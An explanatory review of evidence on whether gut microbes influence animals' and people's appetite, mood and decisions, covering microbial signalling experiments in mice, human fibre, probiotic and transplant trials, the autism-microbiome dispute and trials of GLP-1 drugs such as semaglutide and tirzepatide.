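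The three groups of mice chose different diets, but their choices did not match the donors' diets. Mice with the herbivore's microbes chose more protein relative to carbohydrate, and the trade publication Vitafoods Insights reports that mice with the omnivore's or carnivore's microbes chose less. Kohl says in Live Science's *Do the microbes in your gut influence what foods you like?* that he had expected the carnivore's microbes to make mice eat the high-protein diet. That result would have fit the simplest version of the manipulation hypothesis, in which microbes steer a host towards the food they are used to.

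The groups also differed in the amino acids in their blood and in how their bacteria processed tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. The microbes may have changed which nutrients were available to the mice, and the mice may have adjusted their diets in response. The experiment is good evidence that microbes can influence an animal's choice of diet. It is weaker evidence that the donors' way of life matters, since only one species represented each kind of diet.

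*Dysregulated eating behaviour and microbiota-based interventions targeting eating disorders and food addiction*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with *Drosophila sechellia*, a fruit fly that likes a smell the common laboratory fruit fly avoids. After laboratory flies received *D. sechellia*'s faecal microbes for ten generations, they preferred the smell too. This shows that microbes can influence a preference, but not that the microbes benefit when flies follow the smell.

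The best candidate for manipulation outside infectious disease may be *Providencia*, a bacterium that lives in the gut of the tiny worm *C. elegans*. According to *The Holobiont Blindspot*, *Providencia* makes a chemical that acts on the worm's nervous system and overrides its response to its surroundings. *The modulatory role of gut microbiota on host behavior* reports that the bacterium changes which food the worm prefers, and treats this as manipulation. It could be, but a change in preference meets only the first of Johnson's two requirements. Researchers would still have to show that making the chemical helps *Providencia* spread by changing what the worm eats.

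Manipulation could evolve only if microbes can pass on their effects on behaviour when they move to a new host. Suzuki, Akbuğa-Schön and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that they can in *Selection and transmission of the gut microbiome alone can shift mammalian behavior*. The researchers changed the behaviour of mice by selecting microbial communities and passing them on, without selecting the mice themselves. But because the researchers chose which communities to pass on, the experiment doesn't rule out that competition between strains inside a gut could still eliminate a microbe that uses resources to change its host's behaviour.

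### A sensor for bacteria in the colon

*A gut sense for a microbial pattern regulates feeding* (Liu, Reicher and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of how bacteria might affect a meal. Liu and colleagues studied flagellin, the protein that forms the whip-like tails many bacteria swim with. The immune system detects flagellin with a receptor called TLR5. They found this receptor on many of the colon cells that release PYY, a hormone that restrains appetite, including more than half of those in the last part of the colon.

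To find out what the receptor TLR5 does in PYY cells, the researchers bred mice whose PYY cells lacked it. An automated system recorded nearly 1,900 meals eaten by 32 mice. Mice without the receptor ate about as often as their littermates, but they ate larger meals and gained more weight. The females' meals also lasted longer.

Earlier studies found that mice lacking TLR5 throughout the body become fat, but those mice also have inflammation and a disturbed metabolism, either of which might change how much they eat. The mice in the new study had neither problem. Liu and colleagues also removed, only from the PYY cells, a protein that TLR5 normally works through in immune responses. This did not affect how much the mice ate, so TLR5 seems to influence appetite through a different pathway.

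They then traced that path to the vagus nerve. When they pumped flagellin through the colons of seven mice, the vagus fired faster within seconds. The response disappeared when they silenced the PYY cells with light or blocked the receptor through which PYY acts on the nerve. Vagal neurons alone in a dish did not respond to flagellin. The PYY cells, which are neuropod cells like those that detect sugar higher up the gut, must therefore pass the signal on to the nerve.

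Much of this signal appears separate from nutrient signals. The researchers infused fat or flagellin into the colon while monitoring individual vagal neurons in four mice. Of the 520 neurons that responded, 61% responded only to flagellin, 12% only to fat and 28% to both.

Liu and colleagues kept mice without food overnight and then gave them a small enema of either flagellin or a salt solution. Mice given flagellin took longer to start eating and had eaten less after 20 minutes, but the effect was gone by three hours. Flagellin had no such effect on mice whose PYY cells lacked TLR5, though there were only five mice of each type. The dose was within the range found in fed and fasted mice, and the animals showed no signs of illness. Flagellin also reduced eating in twelve germ-free mice, so the protein can act without live bacteria in the gut.

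This is strong evidence that a bacterial molecule influences how much mice eat. But the molecule is far from controlling their eating, because the hungry mice still ate, only later and somewhat less. The two main results also differ slightly, since removing the receptor made meals larger while the enema mostly delayed the first bites. All the flagellin came from *Salmonella* Typhimurium, and harmless gut bacteria make other versions that may have weaker effects or none. A more natural test would be to change how much flagellin the resident bacteria produce and measure whether the animals' meals change.

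### Who benefits from the signal?

Liu and colleagues found more flagellin in the stool of fed mice than of fasted ones, so a mouse could use the amount of flagellin as a rough measure of how much it has eaten recently. The receptor, hormone and nerve all belong to the mouse, and bacteria need flagellin to swim whether or not an animal can detect it. The most likely explanation is that the mouse's ancestors evolved to use a molecule that was already there. If so, the bacteria affect the mouse's behaviour without manipulating it.

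It is also hard to see what the bacteria would gain from a smaller meal, which leaves them less food. A host that doesn't overeat might live longer, but this would benefit every microbe in the gut, so Johnson's objection applies again. Small meals might also favour swimming bacteria over their competitors, but this would need evidence. *Interactions between toll‐like receptors signaling pathway and gut microbiota in host homeostasis* notes that some bacteria avoid detection by TLR5 by making less flagellin or an altered form of it. They presumably do this to escape the immune system, but it suggests that detection is often bad for them.

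Flagellin levels alone may be a poor predictor of how much an animal will eat. *Role of pattern recognition receptors and microbiota-derived ligands in obesity* reports that people with obesity have more flagellin in their faeces than people of normal weight. If flagellin strongly restrained appetite, one might expect them to have less. Eating more may raise flagellin, or the body may respond less to it when the level stays high, as happens with leptin, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

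Other bacterial molecules seem to work in a similar way. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gabanyi and colleagues, which found that fragments of bacterial cell walls affect appetite and body temperature by acting on neurons in the hypothalamus through a receptor called Nod2. As with flagellin, the animal has a receptor for a molecule that bacteria make for their own purposes. Material from bacterial walls can also affect the vagus, another nerve pathway involved in appetite. *Development of an ex Vivo Method for Multi-unit Recording of Microbiota-Colonic-Neural Signaling* reports that the nerve fired more in all four preparations when this material was applied to the lining of the mouse colon.

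The 2026 review of eating disorders still states that some bacteria increase cravings for the foods they grow on. Yet its first example is *E. coli* proteins that trigger the release of PYY and GLP-1 and suppress appetite. The proteins do this only after the bacteria have grown on available nutrients and stopped multiplying, so the effect seems more like a signal that food has arrived than a way to get more of it.

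### A by-product that suppresses appetite

Research on a common human gut bacterium, *Blautia wexlerae*, comes close to the test Johnson proposed for by-products. In *Blautia wexlerae Transforms Dietary Fatty Acids to Activate Enteroendocrine Signaling*, Zhang, Tanofsky-Kraff and colleagues (2026) found that common dietary fatty acids slowed the growth of most *Blautia* species in a dish. Adding dopamine allowed *B. wexlerae* to grow again in the presence of two of these fatty acids. The bacterium can join fatty acids to dopamine and similar molecules to make compounds called acyl amines. These compounds did not harm it at concentrations at which the fatty acids did.

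Some of these compounds also act on the gut cells that release appetite hormones. Those made with dopamine caused human gut cells in a dish to release up to three times as much GLP-1 as a related compound made by the body did. When the researchers put a mixture of three of them into the stomachs of mice, the mice ate just over a third as much as untreated mice.

The bacterium itself had a weaker effect than the purified compounds. It could not colonise germ-free mice alone, so Zhang and colleagues added it together with *Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron* and compared these mice with mice given only *B. thetaiotaomicron*. On a high-fat diet, males with both species controlled their blood sugar better and released more GLP-1, but they gained just as much weight. Females showed no difference in weight or metabolism. The dopamine compounds were not significantly more abundant in the stool of mice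 with *B. wexlerae*. The work shows that a large dose of the compounds can reduce eating, and that the living bacterium can influence a gut hormone in male mice. It is still uncertain whether the bacterium normally makes enough of the compounds to change appetite.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that *Blautia* probably evolved the ability to make acyl amines as protection from toxic fatty acids, and that this chemistry was later "co-opted by the host". Such protection would help *Blautia* directly, with or without a host. Under the manipulation hypothesis, the compounds could also help *Blautia* by making the host eat less fat, but this would benefit every fat-sensitive species in the gut, including those that don't make the compounds. Zhang and colleagues found that children with more of the *Blautia* genes for making acyl amines ate less fat, but a low-fat diet might simply allow more *Blautia*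 to grow. To confirm the protective explanation, researchers could compare two strains of *B. wexlerae* that differ only in these genes.

Acyl amines may affect other kinds of motivation too. Zhang and colleagues describe a mouse study by Dohnalová and colleagues (2022) in which gut microbes raised the level of acyl amines in the stool. These compounds activated sensory nerves in the gut, which increased dopamine signalling during exercise, and the mice became more active. This is evidence that microbes can influence an animal's motivation to run, but a gut bacterium does not obviously benefit when its host runs farther.

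## Do gut microbes change people's appetite, mood or choices?

Researchers can give a germ-free mouse a new set of microbes and weigh everything it eats, but people already have a full community of gut microbes and eat what they like between laboratory visits. Human trials therefore usually test milder treatments, such as a fibre that bacteria ferment, a sachet of live bacteria or a chemical that bacteria make. Research on appetite has gone furthest, because one promising result led to a much larger trial.

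### Appetite

Propionate, one of the short-chain fatty acids that gut bacteria make from fibre, causes human colon cells in a dish to release PYY and GLP-1. Swallowing propionate on its own is of little use, because it tastes bad and the small intestine absorbs it before it reaches the colon. In *Effects of targeted delivery of propionate to the human colon*, Chambers, Viardot and colleagues (2014) therefore attached it to inulin, a plant fibre that bacteria break down in the colon. They estimated that 10 grams a day of the compound would raise the colon's propionate production two and a half times.

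They first gave 20 volunteers the compound on one occasion and plain inulin on another. The volunteers ate 14% less after the compound (1,013 kilocalories versus 1,175), and 16 of the 20 ate less. PYY and GLP-1 rose at about the time the compound reached the colon. The volunteers did not report feeling less hungry, so this is another case in which how much people ate did not match how hungry they felt.

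The researchers then randomly assigned 60 overweight adults to take the compound or plain inulin every day for 24 weeks, and 49 finished. Only one of the 25 people taking propionate gained 3% or more of their body weight, compared with six of the 24 taking inulin. Chambers and colleagues conclude that propionate prevents weight gain, but if one more person in the propionate group had gained 3%, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Neither of the trial's two main outcomes, change in weight and change in food intake, differed significantly between the groups. The propionate group lost 1.0 kilogram on average and the inulin group gained 0.4. The rise in gut hormones had also disappeared by the end.

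Two short trials support the compound's effect on how much people eat. In *Randomised clinical study*, people who had taken one version of the compound for a week ate 440 kilocalories at a test meal, compared with 704 after plain inulin. A second version, which seems to have released less of its propionate, made no significant difference. In *Effects of Inulin Propionate Ester Incorporated into Palatable Food Products on Appetite*, 21 overweight adults also ate less after a week of bread rolls and smoothies containing the compound, although their gut hormones did not explain the change.

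The larger trial, by many of the same researchers, was *Increase in colonic propionate as a method of preventing weight gain* (Frost, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 270 adults aged 20 to 40 to take the compound or plain inulin for a year. After adjustment for starting weight, the propionate group ended up 1.0 kilogram heavier than the inulin group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 kilograms lighter to 2.4 kilograms heavier. A smaller group ate a test meal at the start and again after a year. The 15 people taking propionate ate slightly more the second time, while the eight taking inulin ate 148 grams less. Eight people are too few to show that propionate increases appetite, but the result gives no sign that propionate reduces it.

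Frost and colleagues suggest that younger adults may be less sensitive to propionate, or that plain inulin was already reducing their appetite. Poor adherence could also have hidden a benefit, since only 48% of the propionate group took at least 80% of their sachets. These explanations are possible, but the simplest reading is that propionate can reduce how much people eat at a meal over a few days, and that nobody has shown that the effect lasts.

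Plain fibre has a better record. *Fiber and Prebiotics* describes a trial in which 48 overweight adults took either a placebo or 21 grams a day of oligofructose (a short form of inulin) for 12 weeks. The fibre group lost 1.0 kilogram, while the placebo group gained 0.5. The fibre group also had lower ghrelin and higher PYY. In *Acute fiber supplementation with inulin-type fructans curbs appetite sensations* (Salmean, 2017), 40 young women took 16 grams of similar fibre or a placebo each day. On the eighth day, the fibre group reported less hunger and ate 21% less at lunch.

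*The effects of chicory inulin-type fructans supplementation on weight management outcomes* (Reimer, Theis and Zanzer, 2024) pooled 29 trials of these fibres with 1,184 people. Those taking fibre ended up 0.97 kilograms lighter than those taking a placebo. The trials varied so much that the difference in a new one could plausibly be anything from 2.9 kilograms lighter to 0.9 kilograms heavier. Two of the three reviewers work for the research institute of BENEO, a company that sells chicory fibre, and the third helped to run the 12-week oligofructose trial. These ties are a reason for caution, though the claimed effect is modest.

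It is less clear that microbes explain why fermentable fibre reduces appetite. The fibre causes gas, which may put people off their food regardless of what signals reach the brain. Hamilton and Bomhof (2023), in *Oligofructose-Enriched Inulin Consumption Acutely Modifies Markers of Postexercise Appetite*, found that a single drink containing 20 grams of fibre reduced hunger after exercise. An effect that fast probably comes from the fibre itself or its fermentation, because one drink has little time to change which bacteria live in the gut.

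Giving people live bacteria is a more direct test. Putz, Wilding and colleagues (2026), in *Do probiotics modulate dietary intake?*, analysed the diets of 53 people, 23 of them with depression, who took either nine species of bacteria or a placebo for three months. The two groups did not differ in their intake of energy, carbohydrate, protein or fat. Some differences appeared in vitamin D intake and the variety of foods eaten, but the researchers examined 16 aspects of diet without correcting for the number of tests. If the 16 were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 56%. The probiotic group also ate a less varied diet than the placebo group before the trial began.

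However, this is weak evidence that the bacteria have no effect. Each person recorded only one day's food at each of four visits, and one day is a poor guide to what someone usually eats. The placebo also contained inulin and a related fibre, which could have fed the bacteria people already had.

A faecal transplant changes the whole microbial community at once, so it should noticeably affect appetite if microbes strongly influence it. Three placebo-controlled trials from 2020 tested capsules of stool from lean donors in people with obesity. Leong and colleagues studied 87 adolescents, Yu and colleagues 24 adults, and Allegretti and colleagues 22 adults. None of the trials found a meaningful effect on body weight or body mass index, and Allegretti's group found no rise in GLP-1 either. The adult trials were small, and donor microbes do not always settle in the recipient's gut. Still, these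 results differ markedly from those in mice, which can become fatter or leaner after receiving a donor's microbes.

Comparing people with and without obesity reveals little about whether gut microbes affect appetite. Sandoval-Valenzuela and Pacheco (2026), in *The Microbiota–Gut–Brain Axis in Obesity*, note that people with obesity often have more short-chain fatty acids in their stool. This seems to contradict the idea that these molecules curb appetite, but stool contains only the fatty acids the body has not absorbed, so it is a poor measure of how much the bacteria made.

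### Mood

In the best-known population study of microbes and mood, Valles-Colomer and colleagues (2019) compared the gut bacteria of 1,054 people in Flanders with their quality of life and whether they had depression. People with depression had less of two groups of bacteria, *Coprococcus* and *Dialister*, even after the researchers allowed for antidepressant use. The researchers found a similar pattern in 1,063 Dutch people. Few studies in this field are as large, and even fewer check their findings in a second population.

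Even a repeated correlation doesn't show whether gut bacteria influence depression or depression influences gut bacteria. Depression changes how people eat, sleep and move, all of which can affect gut bacteria. In the trial by Putz and colleagues, the people with depression took in less folic acid than the others throughout, which suggests they were eating different food.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. Nikolova and colleagues (2023) gave 49 adults whose antidepressants had not fully worked either a 14-strain probiotic or a placebo for eight weeks, alongside their usual medication. Both groups improved, but the probiotic group improved more on several scales. On one widely used depression scale, the difference at four weeks was 0.70 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average). That would be a large benefit, but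 the confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.98. The trial was a pilot, designed mainly to find out whether patients would accept and tolerate the treatment.

Estimates of how much probiotics reduce depression vary widely between pooled analyses. In 2019, Liu, Walsh and Sheehan combined 34 trials of probiotics and prebiotics (fibres that feed gut bacteria). Probiotics reduced depressive symptoms by 0.24 standard deviations, with larger effects in patients than in the general public, and prebiotics had no detectable effect. In 2025, Asad and colleagues combined 23 trials with 1,401 people diagnosed with depression or anxiety, and estimated that probiotics reduced depression by 0.96 standard deviations.

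The second figure is hard to believe. In the largest comparison of antidepressants, published by Cipriani and colleagues in 2018, the drugs beat placebo by about 0.3 standard deviations. Probiotics are unlikely to work three times as well. More likely, small trials with disappointing results went unpublished, or patients guessed which treatment they were taking. Probiotics may well help some people with depression a little, but confirming that would take a trial with several hundred patients.

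Putz and colleagues drew their volunteers from a trial of 86 people in which the same bacteria changed the activity of the vagus nerve but not the overall diversity of gut microbes. The change in nerve activity makes an effect on mood more plausible, but the vagus nerve carries many signals, and its activity can change without affecting how people feel.

### Choice

Only a few trials have looked at decisions. In one, Medawar and colleagues (2024) gave 59 overweight adults 30 grams of inulin a day for two weeks and a placebo for another two, in random order. After each period, the volunteers rated how much they wanted pictured foods while in a brain scanner. After inulin, two brain regions involved in reward responded less to the high-calorie foods that people wanted. The 2026 review *Dysregulated eating behaviour and microbiota-based interventions targeting eating disorders and food addiction*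 apparently describes the same trial and reports that hunger and wanting scores also fell.

Because each person took both supplements, differences between people cannot explain the result. The researchers also registered their main analysis in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. But a weaker response to a picture of cake does not show that someone would turn down the cake itself. *Investigating the impact of microbiome-changing interventions on food decision-making* describes a longer planned trial that should help. It will compare 26 weeks of inulin, a placebo and weekly behavioural sessions in 90 people.

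A stranger claim concerns fairness, which economists study with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, say eight euros for themselves and two for the other player. The second player can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Many people reject low offers like this one, giving up two euros to deny the other player eight, even though someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

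In 2024 Falkenstein and colleagues had about 100 men play this game before and after seven weeks on either a placebo or a synbiotic, a supplement that combines live bacteria with fibre. The men on the synbiotic came to reject more unfair offers, relative to the placebo group. The change was greatest in men who began with a particular imbalance between two large groups of gut bacteria. These men also had lower blood levels of tyrosine, which the body uses to make dopamine.

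If the result holds, it matters more for the reduction claim than another change in what people eat for lunch, because refusing an unfair split looks like a decision on principle. A man who refused would surely give the unfairness as his reason, not his supplement. But the trial showed only that a supplement changed how often men refused. They still had to recognise an offer as unfair, and a typical man presumably still accepted a fair one. As with ghrelin and the sandwich, the supplement influenced the choice but did not control it. This was also a single trial of men playing one game, and the link with their starting bacteria comes from comparing smaller groups within the trial, where chance patterns are common.

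### The dispute over autism

The sharpest criticism of human microbiome research has come from a dispute over whether gut microbes contribute to autism. In *Conceptual and methodological flaws undermine claims of a link*, Mitchell, Dahly and Bishop (2026) reviewed the population studies, mouse experiments and clinical trials cited as evidence, and found all three kinds unconvincing.

The most cited population studies had 7 to 43 people per group, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Link between gut microbiome and autism not backed by science, researchers say* (2025). In The Transmitter's *Going against the gut*, Mitchell says that researchers needed thousands of samples to detect reliably how the microbiome varies with age, smoking or body weight. With a few dozen people and hundreds of bacterial species, some species will differ between any two groups by chance. Researchers find different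 species in different studies, or even opposite changes in diversity, and call them all "dysbiosis", an unhealthy imbalance. Mitchell argues that these contradictions should lower confidence, although they can look like repeated confirmation.

Siblings are a better comparison because they share a home and many genes. Two of the larger studies found no difference between the microbiomes of autistic children and their siblings. Some computer models could tell autistic people from unrelated people by their microbes, but not from their siblings. This suggests the models were detecting differences between households or diets.

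Another weakness of the mouse experiments is that researchers have treated burying marbles, or spending little time with other mice, as a counterpart of autism, and Mitchell doubts that it is one. Three well-known clinical trials of faecal transplants each had between 18 and 49 participants and no placebo group. One followed children for two years, during which many would have changed anyway. A larger trial, with about 50 people in each group, found no benefit.

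Microbiome researchers replied in DeMarco, *Criticism of Autism-Gut Microbiome Research Sparks Pushback*. Shelly Buffington, a neuroscientist at Baylor College of Medicine, said the critics had misunderstood the field, in which researchers study whether microbes modify the risk of autism or could be targeted to treat it. She pointed to a strain of *Lactobacillus reuteri* that improved social behaviour in mice in 2016. Another group later tested the strain in autistic children in a randomised, double-blind trial and reported better social behaviour. Rosa Krajmalnik-Brown, who ran the two-year study, accepted that its behavioural results could reflect a placebo effect. But she said a placebo could not explain why chemicals in the children's blood became more like those of other children. Her group had also run blinded trials but not yet published them.

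The *L. reuteri* trial is the best of these replies, because it has the controls that Mitchell and colleagues found missing elsewhere, and it deserves a larger repeat. The argument about blood chemistry is weaker, because it shows only that a transplant changed the children's bodies, and the dispute is about whether it changed their behaviour. The reply that the field is not looking for a cause doesn't help much either. If changing someone's microbes would improve their social behaviour, then microbes are one cause of that behaviour, even if they did not produce the autism. *The gut microbiome as a modifiable contributor to autism spectrum disorder* (Sclabassi, Hur and colleagues, 2026) takes the more defensible position that microbes may be one contributor among several.

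In Science Media Centre Spain's *An opinion piece refutes studies linking gut microbiota and autism* (2025), the genomics researcher Toni Gabaldón accepts part of the criticism and says that many of the flaws are common across microbiome research. He wants the search for causes to continue, but more rigorously.

### Too many successful transplants

Jens Walter and colleagues had raised a related problem in 2020. They reviewed 38 studies in which researchers gave rodents gut microbes from people with a disease or disorder, and 36 of them reported that some of the condition had passed to the animals. That rate is implausibly high. If microbes contributed to half of the conditions, and every experiment gave the right answer, about 19 studies should have reported a transfer. Many human gut bacteria also fail to settle in mice. Walter and colleagues concluded that researchers were exaggerating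 how often microbes cause disease.

Studies can report too many successes if they count the mice instead of the donors. The Transmitter's *Study of microbiome's importance in autism triggers swift backlash* describes an experiment in which researchers put stool from five autistic boys and three other boys into mice, using at least eight mice for each boy. The mice with stool from autistic boys buried more marbles and spent less time with other mice. The experiment used at least 64 mice but had only eight donors. If one boy's microbes happen to make mice less sociable, all his mice will show it, so together they count as one piece of evidence. The statistician Thomas Lumley reanalysed the data and concluded that a flawed analysis may have produced the finding about sociability.

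In a 2019 critique of research on microbes and the brain, Hooks, Konsman and O'Malley argued that raising an animal without germs, or giving it antibiotics, also changes its immune system and metabolism. So a change in behaviour afterwards does not show that microbes normally influence that behaviour, or that they do so through a special line of communication with the brain.

### How far the criticism applies to appetite and mood

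The criticism of mouse models hardly applies to appetite, because researchers can directly measure the behaviour they want to explain, which is how much a mouse eats. Mice may still respond differently from people, as the transplant trials suggest, but that is a separate problem. The criticism applies more to mood, which researchers have to infer from behaviour. The mice that swam for longer after receiving *Lactobacillus rhamnosus* may have been less despairing, or merely more active.

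Diet is a serious confounder in the Flemish study and in any comparison of people with and without obesity, but not in the randomised trials of propionate, fibre or probiotics. Most of those trials also had placebo groups, which the early autism transplant studies lacked. In the propionate trials and the study by Putz and colleagues, however, the comparison group took inulin, a fibre that may have its own effects, so these trials can show only what the treatment adds to inulin.

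Small samples weaken almost all of these studies. The Flemish study and the year-long propionate trial are exceptions, and, tellingly, the propionate effect disappeared when the sample grew. The depression results have not yet been tested in a larger sample. The point about counting donors matters most for animal experiments, such as the one with microbes from wild rodents.

### What a healthy person might notice

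Trials in healthy people suggest that probiotics have a tiny effect on mood. Ng and colleagues pooled ten probiotic trials in 2018 and found a benefit of about 0.1 standard deviations in healthy volunteers, too small to distinguish from zero. A real effect of that size would move a person of average mood past about four more people in every hundred.

Weight changes in the trials allow a rough estimate of the effect on appetite. The fibre trials typically lasted 12 weeks. If the extra kilogram that people lost was all fat tissue, they were eating about 90 kilocalories a day less, or burning that much more. In the year-long propionate trial, the upper end of the confidence interval was a benefit of at most 0.4 kilograms over plain inulin. Chambers and colleagues estimate that gaining 0.3 to 0.8 kilograms a year reflects a surplus of 50 to 100 kilocalories a day, so any lasting effect of the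 extra propionate was probably no more than about 60 kilocalories a day.

Changing the food itself has a much larger effect on how much people eat. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Health Diet-Compatible Food Substitutions in Obesity*, cite an experiment in which people living in a research unit could eat as much as they wanted. Participants ate about 508 kilocalories more a day when the food was ultra-processed than when it was unprocessed. That difference is more than five times the estimate for fibre, but the experiment did not show that microbes contributed to it.

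These figures measure the effect of adding something to a gut that is already full of microbes. The microbes a person has carried since infancy could matter more, but no trial can remove them all to find out. Some people may also respond much more strongly than the average. If the sandwich buyer began taking a daily fibre supplement, then on present evidence they would most likely still leave the meeting at one o'clock and buy the same sandwich, but perhaps not finish the last few bites.

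## What happens to people's wants when a drug imitates a gut signal?

Changing someone's gut microbes has, at best, a small effect on how much they eat. Drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 have a much larger effect, and trials of these drugs are the best human test of whether a simple bodily signal drives what people want. Researchers randomly assign people to the drug or a placebo and then measure what they eat, and the volunteers, unlike mice, can also say what they want.

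Most of the evidence concerns semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. Tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound, imitates both GLP-1 and another gut hormone, GIP, so a trial of it changes two signals at once.

### A stronger signal than the gut's own

An enzyme breaks down natural GLP-1 within minutes, so the hormone rises after a meal and soon falls again. Semaglutide takes about a week to fall by half, so weekly injections keep its level high whether or not the person has eaten. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, measured about 59,000 picomoles of the drug per litre of plasma, while natural GLP-1 typically reaches a few tens of picomoles per litre after a meal. The drug activates GLP-1 receptors more strongly, and for far longer, than a meal does, but the difference is smaller than these figures suggest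 because nearly all the semaglutide is attached to a blood protein and cannot act until it comes loose.

The drug probably also reaches places that the gut's hormone does not. Much natural GLP-1 disappears before it gets far from the intestine, although the brain makes some of its own. In animals, semaglutide enters brain areas that regulate appetite (Wharton and colleagues, 2023, *Two-year effect of semaglutide 2.4 mg on control of eating*). GLP-1 receptors also occur in the nucleus accumbens and the midbrain, which are involved in reward (*Do GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Alter Brain Responses to Reward-Related Cues?*).

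These trials therefore show what a strong, constant signal can do, much like experiments that use light to activate AgRP neurons in mice. They don't show what natural GLP-1 does after a meal.

### Smaller lunches, returning hunger

Jena Tronieri and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few trials to measure people's meals for more than a year. They assigned 120 adults with overweight or obesity to weekly semaglutide or a placebo for 60 weeks, and everyone received regular counselling on diet and exercise. The volunteers made five-hour laboratory visits at the start and at weeks 20, 40 and 60 (Penn Medicine, *Semaglutide sustains lower calorie intake for more than a year*, 2026). At each visit they ate a standard breakfast, and the researchers later offered them lunch and told them to eat until they were comfortably full.

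The semaglutide group cut their lunches by 292 kilocalories more than the placebo group at week 20, 240 more at week 40 and 270 more at week 60 (HealthDay, 2026). By the end, they had lost 15.1% of their body weight, compared with 3.4% on placebo. At week 20, they also reported less hunger and fewer thoughts about food. Many of these differences were no longer statistically significant at weeks 40 and 60, although the lunches were still much smaller.

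Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, helped pay for the trial, but Penn Medicine states that the company had no part in designing, running or reporting it. The weighed lunches would be hard to bias anyway, and the fading of felt hunger is not a result the company would obviously want.

A difference that is no longer statistically significant may still exist. Hunger ratings are noisy, so a trial of 120 people could easily miss a modest reduction. People who lose a lot of weight also tend to become hungrier, partly because their leptin falls. If the semaglutide group felt about as hungry as people who had lost much less, the drug may still have been reducing their hunger. A second phase of the trial could test this. Veeva's *Semaglutide treatment appetite and eating behavior long term effects*, a trial registry entry, describes a plan to switch 80% of the semaglutide group to placebo for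 12 weeks without telling them. If their hunger then rose above that of people who had taken placebo throughout, the drug must still have been suppressing it.

Wharton and colleagues found a similar pattern in their two-year trial of semaglutide. Ratings of hunger and fullness differed from placebo only at week 20, but people on the drug still reported better control of their cravings at week 104. Someone taking it may therefore be as hungry as they used to be and still find it easier to resist biscuits.

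People on semaglutide can therefore eat less for a year or more without feeling less hungry. The drug may mainly make them feel full sooner once they start eating. That would explain why the semaglutide group stopped earlier when both groups were told to eat until comfortably full. So someone who feels as hungry as ever on the drug could be wrong to conclude that it has stopped working.

### Tirzepatide and the response to food

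In a shorter trial, reported in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025) assigned 114 adults to six weeks of weekly tirzepatide, a placebo or daily liraglutide (an older GLP-1 drug). Before treatment, the tirzepatide group ate about 930 kilocalories at a test lunch. After three weeks, their intake had fallen by about 525 kilocalories more than the placebo group's, and after six weeks the difference was 686. Leaving out people who had felt sick or vomited did not change the conclusions.

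Tirzepatide reduced hunger before lunch, but ratings after lunch changed by similar amounts in all three groups. Martin and colleagues infer that everyone ate until comfortably full and that the tirzepatide group needed less food to feel that way. People on tirzepatide also had weaker cravings for sweets, starches and fatty foods, but not for fruit and vegetables, and said food within reach tempted them less.

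Their restraint, meaning how much they consciously held back from eating, did not clearly change. Their restraint score on the questionnaire rose by 1.3 points more than the placebo group's, but the confidence interval included zero. If restraint did stay the same, people ate half as much without trying harder to resist, unlike in ordinary dieting.

The brain scan results are less convincing than the lunch results. When people saw pictures of food in a scanner, tirzepatide had no detectable effect on their brain response to the most tempting foods as a whole. For foods high in both fat and sugar, four brain regions responded less than in the placebo group at week three. No region did at week six, although the drug's effect on how much people ate at lunch was larger by then. Martin and colleagues suggest that people had got used to the same pictures. The week-three result could also be chance,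 because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Several of the researchers work for Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide.

### Food noise in one patient's brain

Many people who take these drugs say that they quiet "food noise". *Food Noise in Obesity* (Ortiz-Martínez, 2026) describes this as a patients' term for frequent, persistent or intrusive thoughts about food, which may be unwanted or distressing. Two questionnaires now measure it, but researchers have not agreed on what score counts as a problem. In *Retrospective assessment of food noise changes* (2026), 47% to 63% of people agreed with statements describing food noise in the period before they took semaglutide, and 15% to 20% agreed for the period afterwards. However, they rated both periods from memory, and 83% were satisfied with their treatment, which may have made the earlier period seem worse.

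In *Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide*, Choi, Nho and colleagues (2025) compared food noise with activity deep in the brain of a 60-year-old woman with severe obesity and diabetes. An earlier GLP-1 drug had not helped her, and a lower dose of tirzepatide had not reduced her preoccupation with food. Surgeons had placed electrodes in her nucleus accumbens for a trial of brain stimulation, but during the months the paper describes, the device only recorded brain activity. When she craved food, she swiped a magnet over the implant to save the recording.

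In two earlier patients who were not taking tirzepatide, slow electrical activity in the accumbens was stronger during severe preoccupation with food than at rest. The woman had recently increased her tirzepatide dose, and in the second to fourth months after surgery she did not show this difference and reported only five severe episodes. The slow activity reappeared in the fifth month, although by then she was taking the maximum dose. She reported 11 episodes over the next three months, seven of them in a single month. Choi and colleagues estimate that the brain signal changed about seven weeks before the episodes did.

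The timing roughly matches the return of hunger in Tronieri's trial, so the brain may adapt to these drugs in some people. But this is one patient with no comparison, and recovery from surgery or the passage of time could explain the quiet months. The device also captured only ten of her 16 episodes. The recordings make it plausible that tirzepatide affects the accumbens, but they don't show that it acts there directly. A drug that acted only on the hypothalamus could still affect the accumbens, as AgRP neurons do in mice.

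### If it is a hunger signal, why do people drink less?

People taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes or obesity began to report losing interest in alcohol. Klausen and colleagues tested this in 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and were seeking help for an alcohol problem, which was severe in most cases. Everyone was offered talking therapy, and half received the GLP-1 drug semaglutide for 26 weeks. A nurse gave the injections while the patients wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones, so that the click of the semaglutide pen would not reveal who was getting the drug.

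At the start, patients drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30, with heavy drinking defined as at least 60 grams of alcohol in a day for men and 48 for women. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. After adjustment for how much people drank at the start, the difference was 13.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 22.0), or about four days a month. Craving also fell by about three points more with semaglutide than with placebo on a 30-point scale.

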